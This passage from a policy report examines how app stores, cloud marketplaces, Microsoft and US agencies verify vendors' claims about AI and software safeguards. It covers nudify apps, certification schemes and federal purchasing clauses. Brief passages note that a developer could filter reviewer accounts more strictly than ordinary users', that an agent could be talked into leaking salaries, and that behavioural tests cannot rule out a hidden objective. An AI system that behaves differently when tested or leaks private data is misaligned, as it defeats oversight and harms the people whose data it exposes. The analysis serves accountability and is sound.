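*Dangerous by Design*, the Tech Transparency Project's second investigation, published in April, examined how the stores lead people to these apps. The researchers opened new accounts and searched each store for "nudify", "undress", "deepfake", "deepnude", "adult AI", "face swap" and "AI NSFW", then tested the top ten results for each term, again mostly with free features. The searches returned 46 different apps in Apple's store and 49 in Google's. Of these, 18 of Apple's and 20 of Google's could undress women or show them scantily clad.

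The 39% and 41% shares describe what a person looking for an undressing app would find. They aren't failure rates for AI apps in general, because the researchers were searching for offenders. Dividing the 47 apps found in January by Apple's 1.8 million would be just as misleading, since most apps can't edit photographs. The *false acceptance* rate is how often a store admits an app whose claimed safeguard is missing or doesn't work. Estimating it would take a random sample of apps that can edit or generate pictures of people, and neither investigation drew one. Still, the researchers found dozens of failures using only search terms that any store employee could have typed.

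The stores also sold ads for some of these apps. An ad for one was the top result in three of the Apple searches. Google showed a row of sponsored apps, including one with a template for removing a real person's clothes. 404 Media had reported on similar promoted results from Google in 2024, as it notes in *App Stores Push Users Toward Nudify Apps, New Research Shows*. When the researchers typed "AI NS" into Apple's search box, autocomplete suggested "image to video ai nsfw", and that search led to several more undressing apps.

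The Tech Transparency Project suggests that the stores may have been less vigilant because they take a share of the apps' sales. This motive is a guess, but the incentive exists. In the photo store's calculation, commission and advertising income raise the benefit of admitting an app.

9to5Mac's *New report claims App Store search suggestions and ads steered users to 'nudify' apps* contains Apple's fullest reply. Apple said it had removed 15 of the apps, given the developers of six others 14 days to fix them, and found no violation in the remaining seven, so it agreed that there was a problem with 21 of the 28. It also said it had blocked many of the search terms before receiving the findings and had since blocked more. Google said it had suspended many of the apps and was still investigating, and the researchers counted seven removals. Thirty-one of the apps had ratings suitable for minors.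 Google said the International Age Rating Coalition sets the ratings on Google Play, but developers provide the answers on which those ratings are based.

Some of the disagreement is over whether bikini images count as sexual. When the researchers retested three apps that had produced nudes in January, all three had stopped, but they would still put a clothed woman in a bikini. The researchers counted that as an apparent breach of Google's ban on apps that degrade or objectify people. Kindroid, a companion chatbot, refused to produce a topless picture but supplied one in a bikini, and its developer replied that the filter was working "exactly as designed". A deployer and a gatekeeper can both sincerely say that an app blocks sexual edits but mean different things by "sexual".

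Another developer seems not to have known what its app could do. Uncensored AI, an iPhone app, sent requests to xAI's image model and produced a topless picture of the test figure. Its developer told the researchers that "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content", and then tightened the moderation settings. xAI's own app, Grok, refused to undress anyone in the same round of tests. Apple could therefore infer little about an app built on xAI's model from the safeguards in xAI's own app.

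### Google's August 2026 guidance

Four months later, Google told developers how it wanted to examine their AI features. *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Aquino, 2026), a post by a Google safety director, mixes conditions for listing with advice. It refers to "enhanced requirements" for generative AI apps, but presents the specific steps as ways to "prevent unnecessary review delays". The table separates the conditions from the advice as far as the wording allows.

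| Measure | Status | Who produces the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent restricted content and provide in-app reporting | Required by the AI-Generated Content policy | The developer, unless Google tests the app |
| Give reviewers access to all AI features, including paid and geo-fenced ones | Presented as part of the enhanced requirements | Google, when it uses the access |
| Keep records of the safety prompts tested, such as proof that the underlying model refuses | Advised, in case Google has questions | The developer |
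| Add filters for inputs and outputs, try to defeat them, and monitor use | Advised | The developer |
| Test apps repeatedly after listing | Google says that it does this | Google |

Access to paid and country-limited features lets reviewers test what restrictions like Grok's would otherwise keep from them. Without such access, the Tech Transparency Project had to leave many subscription-only templates untested. But the developer knows which account belongs to the reviewer and could apply a stricter filter to it. Google can catch this only by also testing from ordinary accounts, and the post doesn't say whether Google does.

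The records are weaker evidence because the developer chooses the prompts, runs the tests and decides which results to keep. The post sets no minimum number of prompts and no pass rate, and a developer with no records might still pass review if the reviewer has no questions. The records are still better evidence than a ticked box, because Google can repeat any prompt in them and see whether the app refuses. A developer who has to record its tests is also less likely to be surprised by what its app can do.

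Proof that the underlying model refuses has a narrower use, because it only shows how the model handled a particular request under a particular setting, and the app may send something else. Many face-swap apps don't need a written request, since the user supplies a nude picture and a face. In other apps, the user taps a template and never sees the instructions behind it. A record of refused text prompts wouldn't cover either route. Aquino advises developers to check both what goes into the model and what comes out, rather than rely only on its built-in filters. That advice fits the problem better than the suggested proof, because a check on the finished image works whichever route the user took.

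Only the repeated testing doesn't depend on the developer's evidence. Aquino says that Google tests apps throughout their lives for controls against non-consensual sexual images and has reviewed thousands of apps. If so, Google can notice when a developer loosens a filter or switches models after approval. But the post doesn't report how Google chose the apps, what it asked them to do or how many failed. Google has the figures to estimate a false acceptance rate, at least for the apps it tested, but outsiders can't check whether the testing is thorough.

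In one situation, Google acts on a developer's claim without testing it. If a developer advertises on any platform that its app can undress people, Google will take action even if the app can't. This is a sensible use of self-attestation because a developer has little reason to invent a feature that will get its app removed, and a false claim still attracts customers who want such a feature.

### What Apple asks for

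Apple doesn't appear to have publicly asked developers of AI apps for similar records of safety prompts or proof that a model refuses. It relies on its review of each app and update, and on general rules that ban overtly sexual material and require developers to filter users' objectionable content. Apple told 9to5Mac in April that it was adding new AI tools to its moderation, but didn't describe any test that image generators must pass.

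Apple strengthened its enforcement rules in June. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) reports that Apple can remove an app whose developer has no plan for dealing with content violations, and keep it out until the developer can "demonstrate improvements". Apple can also remove developers from its developer programme for serious or repeated violations. A demonstration is more useful than a plan because a reviewer can try to repeat it. Keeping the app out while the developer works on a fix also protects people, though Apple didn't do this with Grok.

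## Microsoft's app marketplace: an unverified questionnaire beside an audited certificate

Employers get many of their AI tools from business marketplaces such as Microsoft's, which lists other companies' apps, add-ins and AI agents for Microsoft 365, the suite that includes Word, Outlook and Teams. Microsoft runs two schemes for these products. In *Publisher Attestation*, the developer fills in a questionnaire. In *Microsoft 365 Certification*, analysts ask for evidence and hired testers attack the system. The schemes cover many of the same topics, so comparing them shows what a gatekeeper gains by checking. It also shows that a gatekeeper can leave claims about AI almost unchecked even when it already has analysts reviewing products.

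Suppose a company sells a Teams agent that answers employees' questions about holidays, benefits and pay, and says the agent won't reveal one employee's salary to another. The rules below would apply to this company.

### The questionnaire

Microsoft requires the questionnaire for all Teams apps. It covers more than 80 factors in security, data handling and legal compliance, and most developers can finish it in an hour or less. Microsoft's developer guide explains that a developer with an attested app can copy that app's answers into the next form and edit them.

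Analysts then check the form for consistency. Microsoft gives a broken link as an example of a problem they might find. Once they approve the answers, Microsoft publishes them for customers with the submission date. Approval lasts a year, but Microsoft may revoke it sooner if it discovers misleading answers or the app has a security failure. Microsoft also warns that it "does not independently verify the information submitted" and that the developer is fully responsible for its accuracy.

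The threat of revocation probably does little to discourage false answers, because somebody has to notice the falsehood first, and a developer who is caught receives detailed feedback on how to correct it. Researchers measured how many privacy labels were false, but outsiders can't easily do the same here because most of the questions concern the developer's internal operations. For example, an app's network traffic doesn't show whether its developer has a disaster recovery plan.

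Microsoft's *Publisher Attestation FAQ* explains each question. The questions cover matters such as where the app stores customer data, whether the developer commissions security tests, and which privacy laws the app complies with. None covers what an AI feature refuses to do. The maker of the pay agent could answer every question truthfully without mentioning the salary safeguard.

### How certification works

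Certification starts with the questionnaire, which the developer must resubmit if its answers are more than three months old. According to Microsoft, the developer then has 14 days to supply diagrams of its system, a map of where data goes, and lists of its software and equipment. An analyst uses these documents to decide which machines and *controls* the assessment will cover. A control is a required security practice, such as encrypting stored data.

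The developer then has 60 days to submit evidence for every control, respond to the analyst's objections and get through a final review. The analyst can allow up to 60 more days for a good reason, such as a delayed security test.

Most of the evidence still comes from the developer, as documents, screenshots, interviews and shared screens. Microsoft asks in its evidence guide for full-screen screenshots that show the web address, logged-in user, date and time. A dishonest developer could stage these, but staging dozens of them takes far more effort than ticking a box, so certification raises what Kartik calls the cost of lying.

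The two schemes also require different evidence for the same claim. On the questionnaire, a developer can answer "yes" when asked whether the app complies with SOC 2, a framework under which an outside auditor reports on a company's controls. For SOC 2 to count towards certification, the developer has to submit a recent report that covers the systems running the app. Microsoft won't accept a self-assessment under the payment card industry's security standard.

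Analysts examine only a small sample of machines. They look at one if the system has up to five components, two if it has six to ten, three if it has 11 to 30, and four if it has more. If four of a company's 40 servers had no malware protection and the analyst picked four servers at random, the sample would miss all the unprotected ones 64% of the time. In practice, analysts choose machines to cover different types, functions and locations, so they have a better chance of finding a fault shared by every server of one type. They can also enlarge the sample if the machines they examine differ.

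Each control is worth one to three points, depending on how risky its absence would be. An app must score a minimum percentage in application security, in operational security, and in data handling and privacy. Microsoft keeps the minimums secret, which makes it harder for developers to do just enough to pass but also leaves buyers unable to tell how many controls a certified app might lack. Some gaps cause failure regardless of the score, including password-only sign-in for administrators, missing malware protection, poor patching, and permissions the app doesn't need.

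Any app that connects to non-Microsoft services also needs a yearly *penetration test*, in which an independent company attacks it to look for weaknesses. Certain findings, such as a web form that lets an attacker send commands to the database, block certification until the developer fixes them. Microsoft pays for up to 12 days of manual testing if the developer doesn't already commission tests, but only after analysts have approved half of the controls. Other developers hire their own testers, which raises the question, discussed later, of how reliable an auditor is when the audited firm pays.

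Certification comes close to meeting Spence's condition for an informative signal, because it is harder for careless companies to get. They have to fix their security first, while a company that already patches its servers and restricts administrator access mainly has to document what it does. Microsoft's free testing doesn't change this, because it makes the examination cheaper without lowering the standard.

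### The AI controls

The application security area includes a set of controls called "Responsible AI", which analysts assess differently. Microsoft says they read the developer's answers alongside the app's *manifest*, a file that describes the app to Microsoft 365. This helps them understand how the app works with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and what it does on the customer's behalf. They approve the controls, subject to the usual quality checks, if the answers fit the app's expected functionality and either Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard or the guidance in NIST's online resource centre for trustworthy AI.

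The maker of the pay agent might write that the agent confirms who is asking before it discusses salaries. An analyst could find this claim consistent with the manifest and both sets of guidance, and approve it. The published procedure doesn't require anyone to test the claim by asking the agent for a colleague's salary. For malware protection, by contrast, the developer has to show that the software is running on each machine in the sample.

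This review is still better than the questionnaire. If a developer claims that an agent only reads documents but the manifest shows that it can also send email, the analyst can catch the discrepancy. But the review mostly concerns whether a safeguard exists, not whether it works or will remain in place after the next update. Developers of certified apps have to tell Microsoft about significant changes between yearly reviews, but Microsoft's overview doesn't specify whether switching to a new AI model counts as one.

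The pay agent's buyers can learn from a certified badge that people outside the company have examined how it encrypts data, controls access and patches its servers, and that an analyst has compared the agent's permissions with what it needs. The permissions check can be a strong protection against AI failures, because an agent with no access to payroll files can't leak them, whatever a user types. But an agent that answers questions about pay needs those files, so its buyers depend on the safeguard that nobody was required to test.

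A penetration tester might find the problem anyway. Microsoft fails an app for any significant technical vulnerability that gives an attacker easy access to a large amount of personal data, and a tester might reasonably apply that rule to an agent that can be talked into listing everyone's salary. But the flaws Microsoft names are familiar weaknesses in websites and servers, and a tester could check for all of them without trying to persuade the agent to do anything.

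### The store's own tests of AI content

Microsoft checks AI safeguards most closely when a developer submits an app to the Teams Store, a review that is separate from both schemes. Apps that generate content with AI must label that content, moderate it and let users report objectionable material. Microsoft lists failure to meet these requirements among the most common reasons for rejecting an app, so its reviewers evidently check for them.

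Unlike an analyst reading a description, these reviewers sign in with accounts the developer supplies, try the app's commands and follow its workflows. They could ask the pay agent for somebody else's salary. But Microsoft's guidance to developers doesn't set a minimum number of attempts or a failure rate that would lead to rejection. The developer also knows which accounts the testers will use, as with Google's reviewer access.

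### What Teams administrators see

An employer's IT administrators make the final decision about which Teams apps its staff can use, and they rely partly on Microsoft's labels. *Microsoft 365 Certification* (Mawani, 2025) explains the three labels to them. "Publisher Verified" confirms the developer's identity, "Publisher Attested" means that the developer has assessed the app's security itself, and "Microsoft 365 Certified" means that the app has passed an audit. Developers of certified apps can let administrators read the evidence behind the certificate.

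A blue checkmark appears beside both attested and certified apps on the screen where an administrator approves an app's permissions, according to Microsoft's *App compliance program for security, data handling, and privacy*. Other screens have separate icons for them, but an administrator who relies on the checkmark alone could mistake a questionnaire that takes an hour for an audit that takes months. Microsoft has also announced that administrators can set one rule for all certified apps, so a certified app can be admitted without anyone at the administrator's company looking at it.

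In 2026 Microsoft added an evaluation score to the Teams administrators' console. Administrators can set requirements such as SOC 2 certification, compliance with European privacy law and the region where data is stored once, and the system then scores each app and agent by how many it meets (Microsoft, 2026). A preview began in February, and Microsoft scheduled the general release for late September to early October. The score doesn't block or allow apps by itself, but Microsoft presents it as a way to make approval decisions faster and more consistent.

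The announcement doesn't name the source of the data, but Microsoft's other notices suggest one. In its product roadmap, Microsoft (2025) says the feature automates the review of "trust data" that administrators had been doing by hand. In an earlier notice, Microsoft says that administrators see details "as self-attested" by the developer for apps without certification. For apps that are neither certified nor self-attested, the console uses data from Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps, a security product, where available, an addition Microsoft (2025) announced separately. The score therefore very probably draws on unverified answers, unless Microsoft excludes them without saying so.

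If it does, the pay agent could get full marks on all three example requirements because its maker ticked three boxes. A certified rival would get the same score after an analyst had read its auditor's report. The administrator can open a detailed report on each requirement, but a single number in a sortable column makes that easy to skip. None of Microsoft's three examples concerns AI safeguards, so an agent that gives out salaries could get a perfect score even if the score were based entirely on audited facts.

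### AWS and Google Cloud

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has listed AI agents as a product type in its marketplace since July 2025. Under its seller terms, last updated on 30 September 2026, the seller is "solely responsible" for its products. AWS may review or test any product at any time, including to check whether its description is accurate, and may remove it for any reason. The terms therefore allow AWS to test every agent's safeguards but don't require it to test any.

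AWS's checks depend partly on where the software runs. AWS reviews every hosted product's listing when the seller submits it and continues to review products afterwards. If a hosted product also installs packaged software in the buyer's own account, the seller must prove that the package passed a scan for critical vulnerabilities. Such a scan looks for known flaws in code, so it can't show what an agent will say. It also doesn't cover the part of a hosted agent that runs on the seller's machines, because that part isn't in the package.

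According to its *Document history*, AWS introduced security policies for hosted software in April 2026, covering areas such as data protection, vulnerability management and incident response. In October 2025, it had added a note about confirming that AI agents use reasoning models and can act autonomously. The note helps keep ordinary software out of the agent category, but an agent can meet both conditions and have no safeguards.

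AWS treats safeguards partly as a separate purchase. Kurakundi and Ho's *AWS Partner Guide to AI Agents and Tools in AWS Marketplace* lists guardrails among the tools that sellers can offer alongside agents. Its example is a human resources agent whose guardrails stop it from sharing confidential employee information. A company shopping for the pay agent would have to check whether it included such a guardrail.

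AWS has also documented a way to keep evidence current. Its Vendor Insights dashboard takes some settings directly from the seller's AWS account. AWS says that if a storage area that should be private became public, the dashboard would change that control from "Compliant" to "Undetermined". A similar feed could report the moderation setting that an app sends to its model supplier. The photo store couldn't see that setting.

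Google Cloud's *Publish your AI agent* requires marketplace sellers to pass reviews of the product details, pricing and technical integration, and to validate the *Agent Card*, a file in which the seller describes what the agent can do. Google's staff then begin their own validation and testing. A Google Cloud onboarding guide also lists security and business reviews. Sellers must also show that they host the product mainly on Google's cloud, and must pass a new review after any change that affects compliance with the marketplace's listing rules.

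Sinha and Schulz (2025), in *Scaling AI agents with Google Cloud Marketplace and Gemini Enterprise*, tell customers that the agents on Google's cloud marketplace are "pre-vetted". The validation they describe shows that an agent works with Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace AI service, and with a shared protocol that lets agents communicate. A buyer could easily take "pre-vetted" to mean more. Google's phone store requires generative AI apps to prevent restricted content, but the cloud marketplace's listing requirements have no similar rule.

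Google knows more than most gatekeepers about what some agents are built on. Agents in the Gemini Enterprise app must use Gemini or another model deployed through Google's platform, according to a 2026 seller guide from Google Cloud. But an app can do things that the model supplier's own app won't do, as the Tech Transparency Project found with xAI's image model.

The table sets out how the three companies divide the work.

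| Gatekeeper's process | What the gatekeeper checks | What it takes on the seller's word | What the buyer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's questionnaire | Whether the answers are complete and consistent | The answers themselves | Whether they are true |
| Microsoft's certification | Evidence of security and privacy controls, and the app's permissions | Most of what the seller says about AI safeguards | Whether those safeguards work |
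| Microsoft's Teams Store tests | Whether the app functions, and whether it labels and moderates AI content | That other users get the same treatment as testers | How often moderation fails |
| AWS Marketplace | Listing details and security scans | How an agent behaves, unless AWS chooses to test it | Whether an agent has guardrails and they work |
| Google Cloud Marketplace | Listing, pricing, hosting, security and integration | How an agent handles forbidden requests, as far as the published rules show | Whether it refuses them reliably |

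Business buyers are better able to fill these gaps than someone downloading a phone app. They often have IT staff, and Kurakundi and Ho advise sellers to offer free trials. But leaving the testing to buyers is wasteful. If 200 companies each spent four hours trying to make the pay agent reveal salaries, they would spend 800 hours learning roughly what a marketplace could learn in 40 and publish to everyone. Companies too small to have IT staff would probably skip the test and trust the checkmark.

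## The US government's software attestation form and its AI purchasing rules

The US government has more power over its suppliers than most customers of Microsoft's marketplace do, because it writes its own contract terms and employs people who could test what it buys. Yet from 2022 to January 2026, its general rule for buying software relied on a statement signed by the vendor. Its newer rules for AI models call for more documents, and a contract clause that took effect in October 2026 expressly lets officials run their own tests.

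### What vendors signed

The software rule was a response to the SolarWinds breach of 2020, in which alleged Russian hackers got into federal agencies through a tainted software update. Inspecting the update would probably not have helped the agencies, because it came from the real vendor with a valid digital signature. The weakness was in how the vendor built its software, which customers can't see, so the government decided to ask vendors how they build their software.

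Young (2022), in the memo *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (M-22-18), told agencies to get a self-attestation from a software producer before using its product. Shalanda Young then ran the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets purchasing policy. The memo covered operating systems, applications, cloud services and products containing software, so an AI assistant sold as a cloud service needed a statement too. Young preferred statements that covered a whole company or product line, so that vendors could give the same one to every agency. This saved paperwork, but it let one signature cover dozens of products built by different teams.

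OMB and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, released a common form in March 2024. The vendor's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed it. The signer vouched for four groups of practices:

- building software in protected environments, with measures such as multi-factor sign-in, activity logs and encrypted passwords
- making a good-faith effort to keep the supply of source code trustworthy
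- keeping records of where the company's own code and outside components came from, as far as feasible
- scanning for vulnerabilities before each release, fixing them, and letting outsiders report them

The signer also promised to tell agencies if any of this stopped being true. The form included a warning that *wilfully* false statements could be a crime, but this had little force for an executive who hadn't asked the engineers. Every item concerned how the company builds software, so the maker of the pay agent could have signed truthfully even while its agent was disclosing salaries.

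An outside assessment could replace the signature. The assessor had to be certified by FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, or approved by the agency, and had to assess the software against NIST's guidance. This route was also open for open-source software, which may have no company to sign the form. An agency could require an outside assessment for critical software.

A vendor that couldn't vouch for every practice could still sell its software to an agency. It had to name the practices it didn't follow, explain how it was reducing the risk, and draw up a plan with milestones for closing the gaps. The agency could use the software if it found these documents satisfactory, and neither side could publish them. This was one of the better ideas in the scheme, because a vendor has less reason to lie if it can admit a gap in private and keep its customer.

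After a 2023 update, an agency that wanted to keep using a product whose vendor couldn't attest had to ask OMB to extend the deadline, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington. This gave agency staff a reason to hope the vendor would attest, and made admitting a gap more awkward.

### Why the government dropped the requirement

*Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), issued as memo M-26-05, withdrew both earlier memos on 23 January. Russell Vought, OMB's current director, wrote that they had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also faulted them for keeping agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and for neglecting insecure hardware.

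The claim that the form was burdensome is the weakest of these. SAFECode, a software industry group, replied that it hadn't found the form especially burdensome, since vendors only had to state that they followed the practices, not compile evidence. Its main complaint had been that the form covered too few of NIST's recommended practices. Nick Leiserson, a cybersecurity official under President Biden, made a similar point in CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds ‘burdensome’ Biden-era secure software memo*, citing a government estimate that the form took three hours and 20 minutes to complete. Both expected more paperwork if each agency now wrote its own requirements.

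But a form this cheap is also weak evidence. If staff time costs $150 an hour, filling it in costs careful and careless vendors alike about $500, so it fails Spence's condition, as a ticked box does. Agencies could know from the form only that an executive had said the vendor was following best practices, although SAFECode wrote that they "could know" that vendors who attested were following them.

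"Unproven" is a fairer criticism. Neither SAFECode nor Leiserson cited any measurement of whether vendors that signed the form had fewer vulnerabilities or breaches. Vought cited no evidence that the form had failed either, and the separate agency policies that replace it are just as unproven. The form may have done some good by prompting executives to ask their engineers whether the statement was true before signing, but nobody in the dispute quantified this effect.

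OMB could have got a rough answer with little effort if officials had picked 50 signed forms at random and asked each signer for its vulnerability scans and access logs. Young's memo called for a central collection of the forms and let agencies ask vendors for supporting records. According to SAFECode, a company with a mature security programme produces such records anyway, so honest vendors would have had little extra work.

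Vought also objected to treating all software alike. The objection has some merit, because a signed form adds little for a harmless program and is not nearly enough for one that runs a power grid. But the form was only a minimum, and agencies could already demand an outside assessment of critical software. Leiserson said the withdrawal left nothing in the form's place. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and adopt security policies that match their risks, but they no longer have to obtain any particular evidence from a vendor.

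Agencies may still use the common form, or write contracts that entitle them to a *software bill of materials*, a list of the components in a program. For cloud products, Vought advised agencies to ask for a list covering the system customers actually use, which can differ from the vendor's test system. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* advises contractors to watch for each agency's own requirements.

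### The documents an AI vendor supplies

Six weeks before dropping the software form, Vought introduced a new paperwork requirement for AI. His memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), implements President Trump's order against "woke AI". It applies to large language models that agencies buy, except in national security systems, and sets two principles. *Truth-seeking* means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* means that it shouldn't favour a political viewpoint unless the user asks for one. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

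Agencies must request four kinds of material from every vendor and may request more if the planned use warrants it. The table shows who, if anyone, would have tested the model to produce each item.

| Material | What it contains | Who tests the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimum** | | |
| Acceptable use policy | Appropriate and inappropriate uses | Nobody |
| Model, system or data card | Summary of training, known risks and benchmark scores | Usually the developer |
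| User resources | Tutorials and guides | Nobody |
| Feedback channel | An inbox or contact for reporting biased or false answers | Users, in effect, after the purchase |
| **Enhanced** | | |
| Training and configuration | Steps affecting accuracy, standing instructions, filters, attempts to provoke bias, work done abroad, changes made for foreign regulators | The developer, where it tried to provoke bias |
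| Evaluations | Results and methods of bias tests, and benchmark scores | The vendor |
| Customer controls | Adjustable instructions and filters, source citations, tools for comparing models' answers | The agency, if it uses the comparison tools |
| Outside modifications | Filters, instructions or training added by a vendor that didn't develop the model | Nobody, unless the vendor tested its changes |

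An agency could meet the minimum by collecting three documents and an email address. The enhanced material is much more informative, especially when the vendor explains its test method. Vought's example is *prompt pairs*, in which a tester makes the same request about two opposing political positions and compares the model's answers. If the model argues vigorously for one side and reluctantly for the other, the tester has found a difference that others can reproduce. An agency could run the same pairs itself, but the memo doesn't require it to.

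Jose Arrieta, a former chief information officer at the US health department, welcomed the memo because it gives purchasing staff backing to ask vendors harder questions. But he asked Federal News Network how agencies could audit a model without an explicit audit policy.

Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce answers. Anyone who obtains the weights can run a copy of the model, so a vendor has good reason to refuse. The government loses little by following this advice here, because officials can test for slanted answers by questioning the finished product. Weights would matter more to someone looking for a hidden objective, since Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can't rule one out.

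Agencies have a harder problem when they buy through a reseller, which may know little about how the developer trained the model. Vought acknowledges that the reseller's access to information depends on the developer's willingness to help. But the reseller knows what it has added itself, so it can answer the request about outside modifications.

### Making the requirements material to payment

Vought told agencies to label the relevant requirements as *material* to a vendor's eligibility and payment, or important enough that a breach would justify refusing or ending the contract. The label can also matter under the False Claims Act, the fraud law behind the cases against defence contractors in the next section.

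The label is meant to support termination when a vendor refuses to correct a problem the agency has identified, so a vendor that fixes the problem can expect to keep the contract. That is reasonable for an honest mistake, since no model answers perfectly. But it gives a vendor little reason to test its product before the sale, because it can wait for complaints and repair whatever users find.

Withholding payment also puts little pressure on a vendor that charges almost nothing. Laura Stanton, a senior purchasing official, said in late 2025 that agencies could get organisation-wide licences to leading models for $1 or less. A vendor charging that little would care more about losing its foothold in government. The low price also lets an agency test a model cheaply for months before depending on it.

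### How the Energy Department applies the rules

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an 8 May letter to its contracting officers, turns Vought's memo into a purchasing procedure. It applies to purchases in which AI is a main part. For now it excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

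Suppose an office in the department wants a chatbot to answer the public's questions about gas boilers, heat pumps and rebates. Following the steps in the letter, the office assesses the chatbot's likely impact before inviting bids, including privacy, security and what bias testing it will need. If it rates the impact as high, the chief AI officer must agree in writing before the office awards the contract, and lawyers and security staff must review the purchase. There may be no product to test at this stage, so no one can expect more than paperwork.

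Bidders then have to meet minimum thresholds for accuracy and submit a plan for testing and reducing bias. A contract clause makes the winner responsible for testing the chatbot for political and demographic bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and for repeating the tests every year. The government gets a summary only if it asks for one, so an official could go through the whole contract without seeing any results.

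The clause is also unclear about who chooses the test questions. It refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", so either side could write them. A contractor could include questions about tax and immigration but omit gas boilers, the subject on which this office most needs a neutral answer from the chatbot.

The letter is stricter about testing before launch. AI systems *must* undergo validation testing for accuracy, bias, security weaknesses and robustness before the department uses them. This goes further than Vought's memo, but the letter doesn't specify who does the testing. The office could have its own staff question the chatbot for a day, or accept the contractor's report that the chatbot passed. Either would seem to satisfy the rule, but only the first would give the office evidence that doesn't rest on the contractor's word.

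The contractor must give notice before making changes likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety, so the office can test the new version first. It must also give the government ways to log conversations and monitor safeguards, which would let an official read a sample of real answers. If the chatbot breaks the rules, the contractor gets time to correct it. After that, the department can withhold payment, switch off particular functions, record the failure for future buyers or pursue termination.

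### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, published three versions of its AI clause. It released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March, then postponed adoption and gave companies more time to comment. It released a revised draft in June and issued the final text in late September as a *class deviation*, a departure from its normal purchasing rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking.

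The clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it will remain policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation, and that officials may add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to include it in its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts on 6 November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Formal rulemaking is still to come, with another round of public comment.

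Under the clause, the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of a language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. An agency can therefore check a vendor's claims without first persuading the vendor to cooperate. The government can also suspend use of the model at any time. But like AWS's right to test products in its marketplace, the right to assess a model doesn't require anyone to run a test.

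BSA, a software industry group, asked GSA to base its tests on widely available methods instead of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". If the standard is secret, vendors can't tell what they have to achieve, and the public can't tell whether the government is measuring bias or punishing answers it dislikes. GSA could publish the criteria and the scoring method and keep only the questions secret, so that vendors can't tune their models to pass them.

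The criteria need to be clearer first. The government may test for "unsolicited ideological content", but Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what the phrase means and that different people could read it very differently (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Two officials could ask the same chatbot the same question about gas boilers and disagree about whether it had failed.

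GSA also softened what vendors must promise. An earlier draft banned embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" in a model, but the final clause requires "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective. The change is realistic, because no vendor can guarantee that a model will never give a slanted answer. But a bad test result no longer proves that the vendor broke its promise, since the vendor may have made reasonable efforts and failed. To show a breach, the agency would have to find out what the vendor did, and for that it would rely on the vendor's own documents. Contractors must still supply documentation and testing methods on request.

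The AI purchasing rules give updates more attention than the software form did. The clause on model changes combines notice of a change with access to the replacement model and tests run by the buyer, and *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends it to private buyers for that reason. Contractors also have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less reliable. They can't report a decline they haven't measured, so this duty works best for contractors that already retest their models.

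Many contractors will sell a model that another company built. The clause requires them to use their best efforts to vet subcontractors, and they demonstrate compliance partly by collecting the subcontractors' attestations. The official in charge of the contract may then be relying on one company's signed statement about another company's signed statement.

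## Self-scored cybersecurity among US defence contractors

The government's AI purchasing clauses are too new to have a track record, but the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has long used a similar arrangement for ordinary cybersecurity. Its suppliers grade their own protection of sensitive files. The department buys from about 200,000 companies, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. Inspectors have checked some of these companies, which gives some idea of how reliable self-reported compliance is when large contracts depend on it.

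### How a contractor works out its score

A company that makes landing-gear brackets may hold drawings that aren't classified but can't be made public. The government calls such material *controlled unclassified information*. Since 2017, defence contractors that handle it have had to follow a NIST standard, SP 800-171, whose 110 requirements include staff training, two-factor sign-in and monitoring for risks.

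A company calculates its score by starting at 110 and subtracting five, three or one points for each requirement it hasn't met, depending on how much harm the gap could cause. With few exceptions, a half-finished measure counts as unmet. Because many requirements are worth more than one point, the total can fall below zero, to a minimum of −203. If the bracket maker meets every requirement except two-factor sign-in, it scores 105, which looks close to perfect even though one stolen password might be enough to get at the drawings.

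The company enters the score in a government database. According to the Department of War, a senior company official must affirm that the company complies after each assessment and every year after that, or the assessment lapses. A company can post a *conditional* pass with a score of 88, as the accounting firm BDO explains in *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*. The company may postpone only certain requirements and must meet them within 180 days.

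A score is easier to check than a ticked box because an assessor can go through the same list of requirements and recompute it. Until someone does, the score is still only the company's claim, and an optimistic company can easily score itself too high. The company judges for itself whether it meets each requirement and decides which of its computers handle the drawings. If it overlooks an engineer's laptop, the laptop's weaknesses don't lower the score.

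### What the Inspector General found

In 2019 the department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, reported that contractors weren't consistently meeting the requirements. According to GAO, that report led the department to set up a programme to check contractors' compliance. In 2022 the Inspector General found that all ten research contractors it reviewed had violated the standard, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the think tank CSIS.

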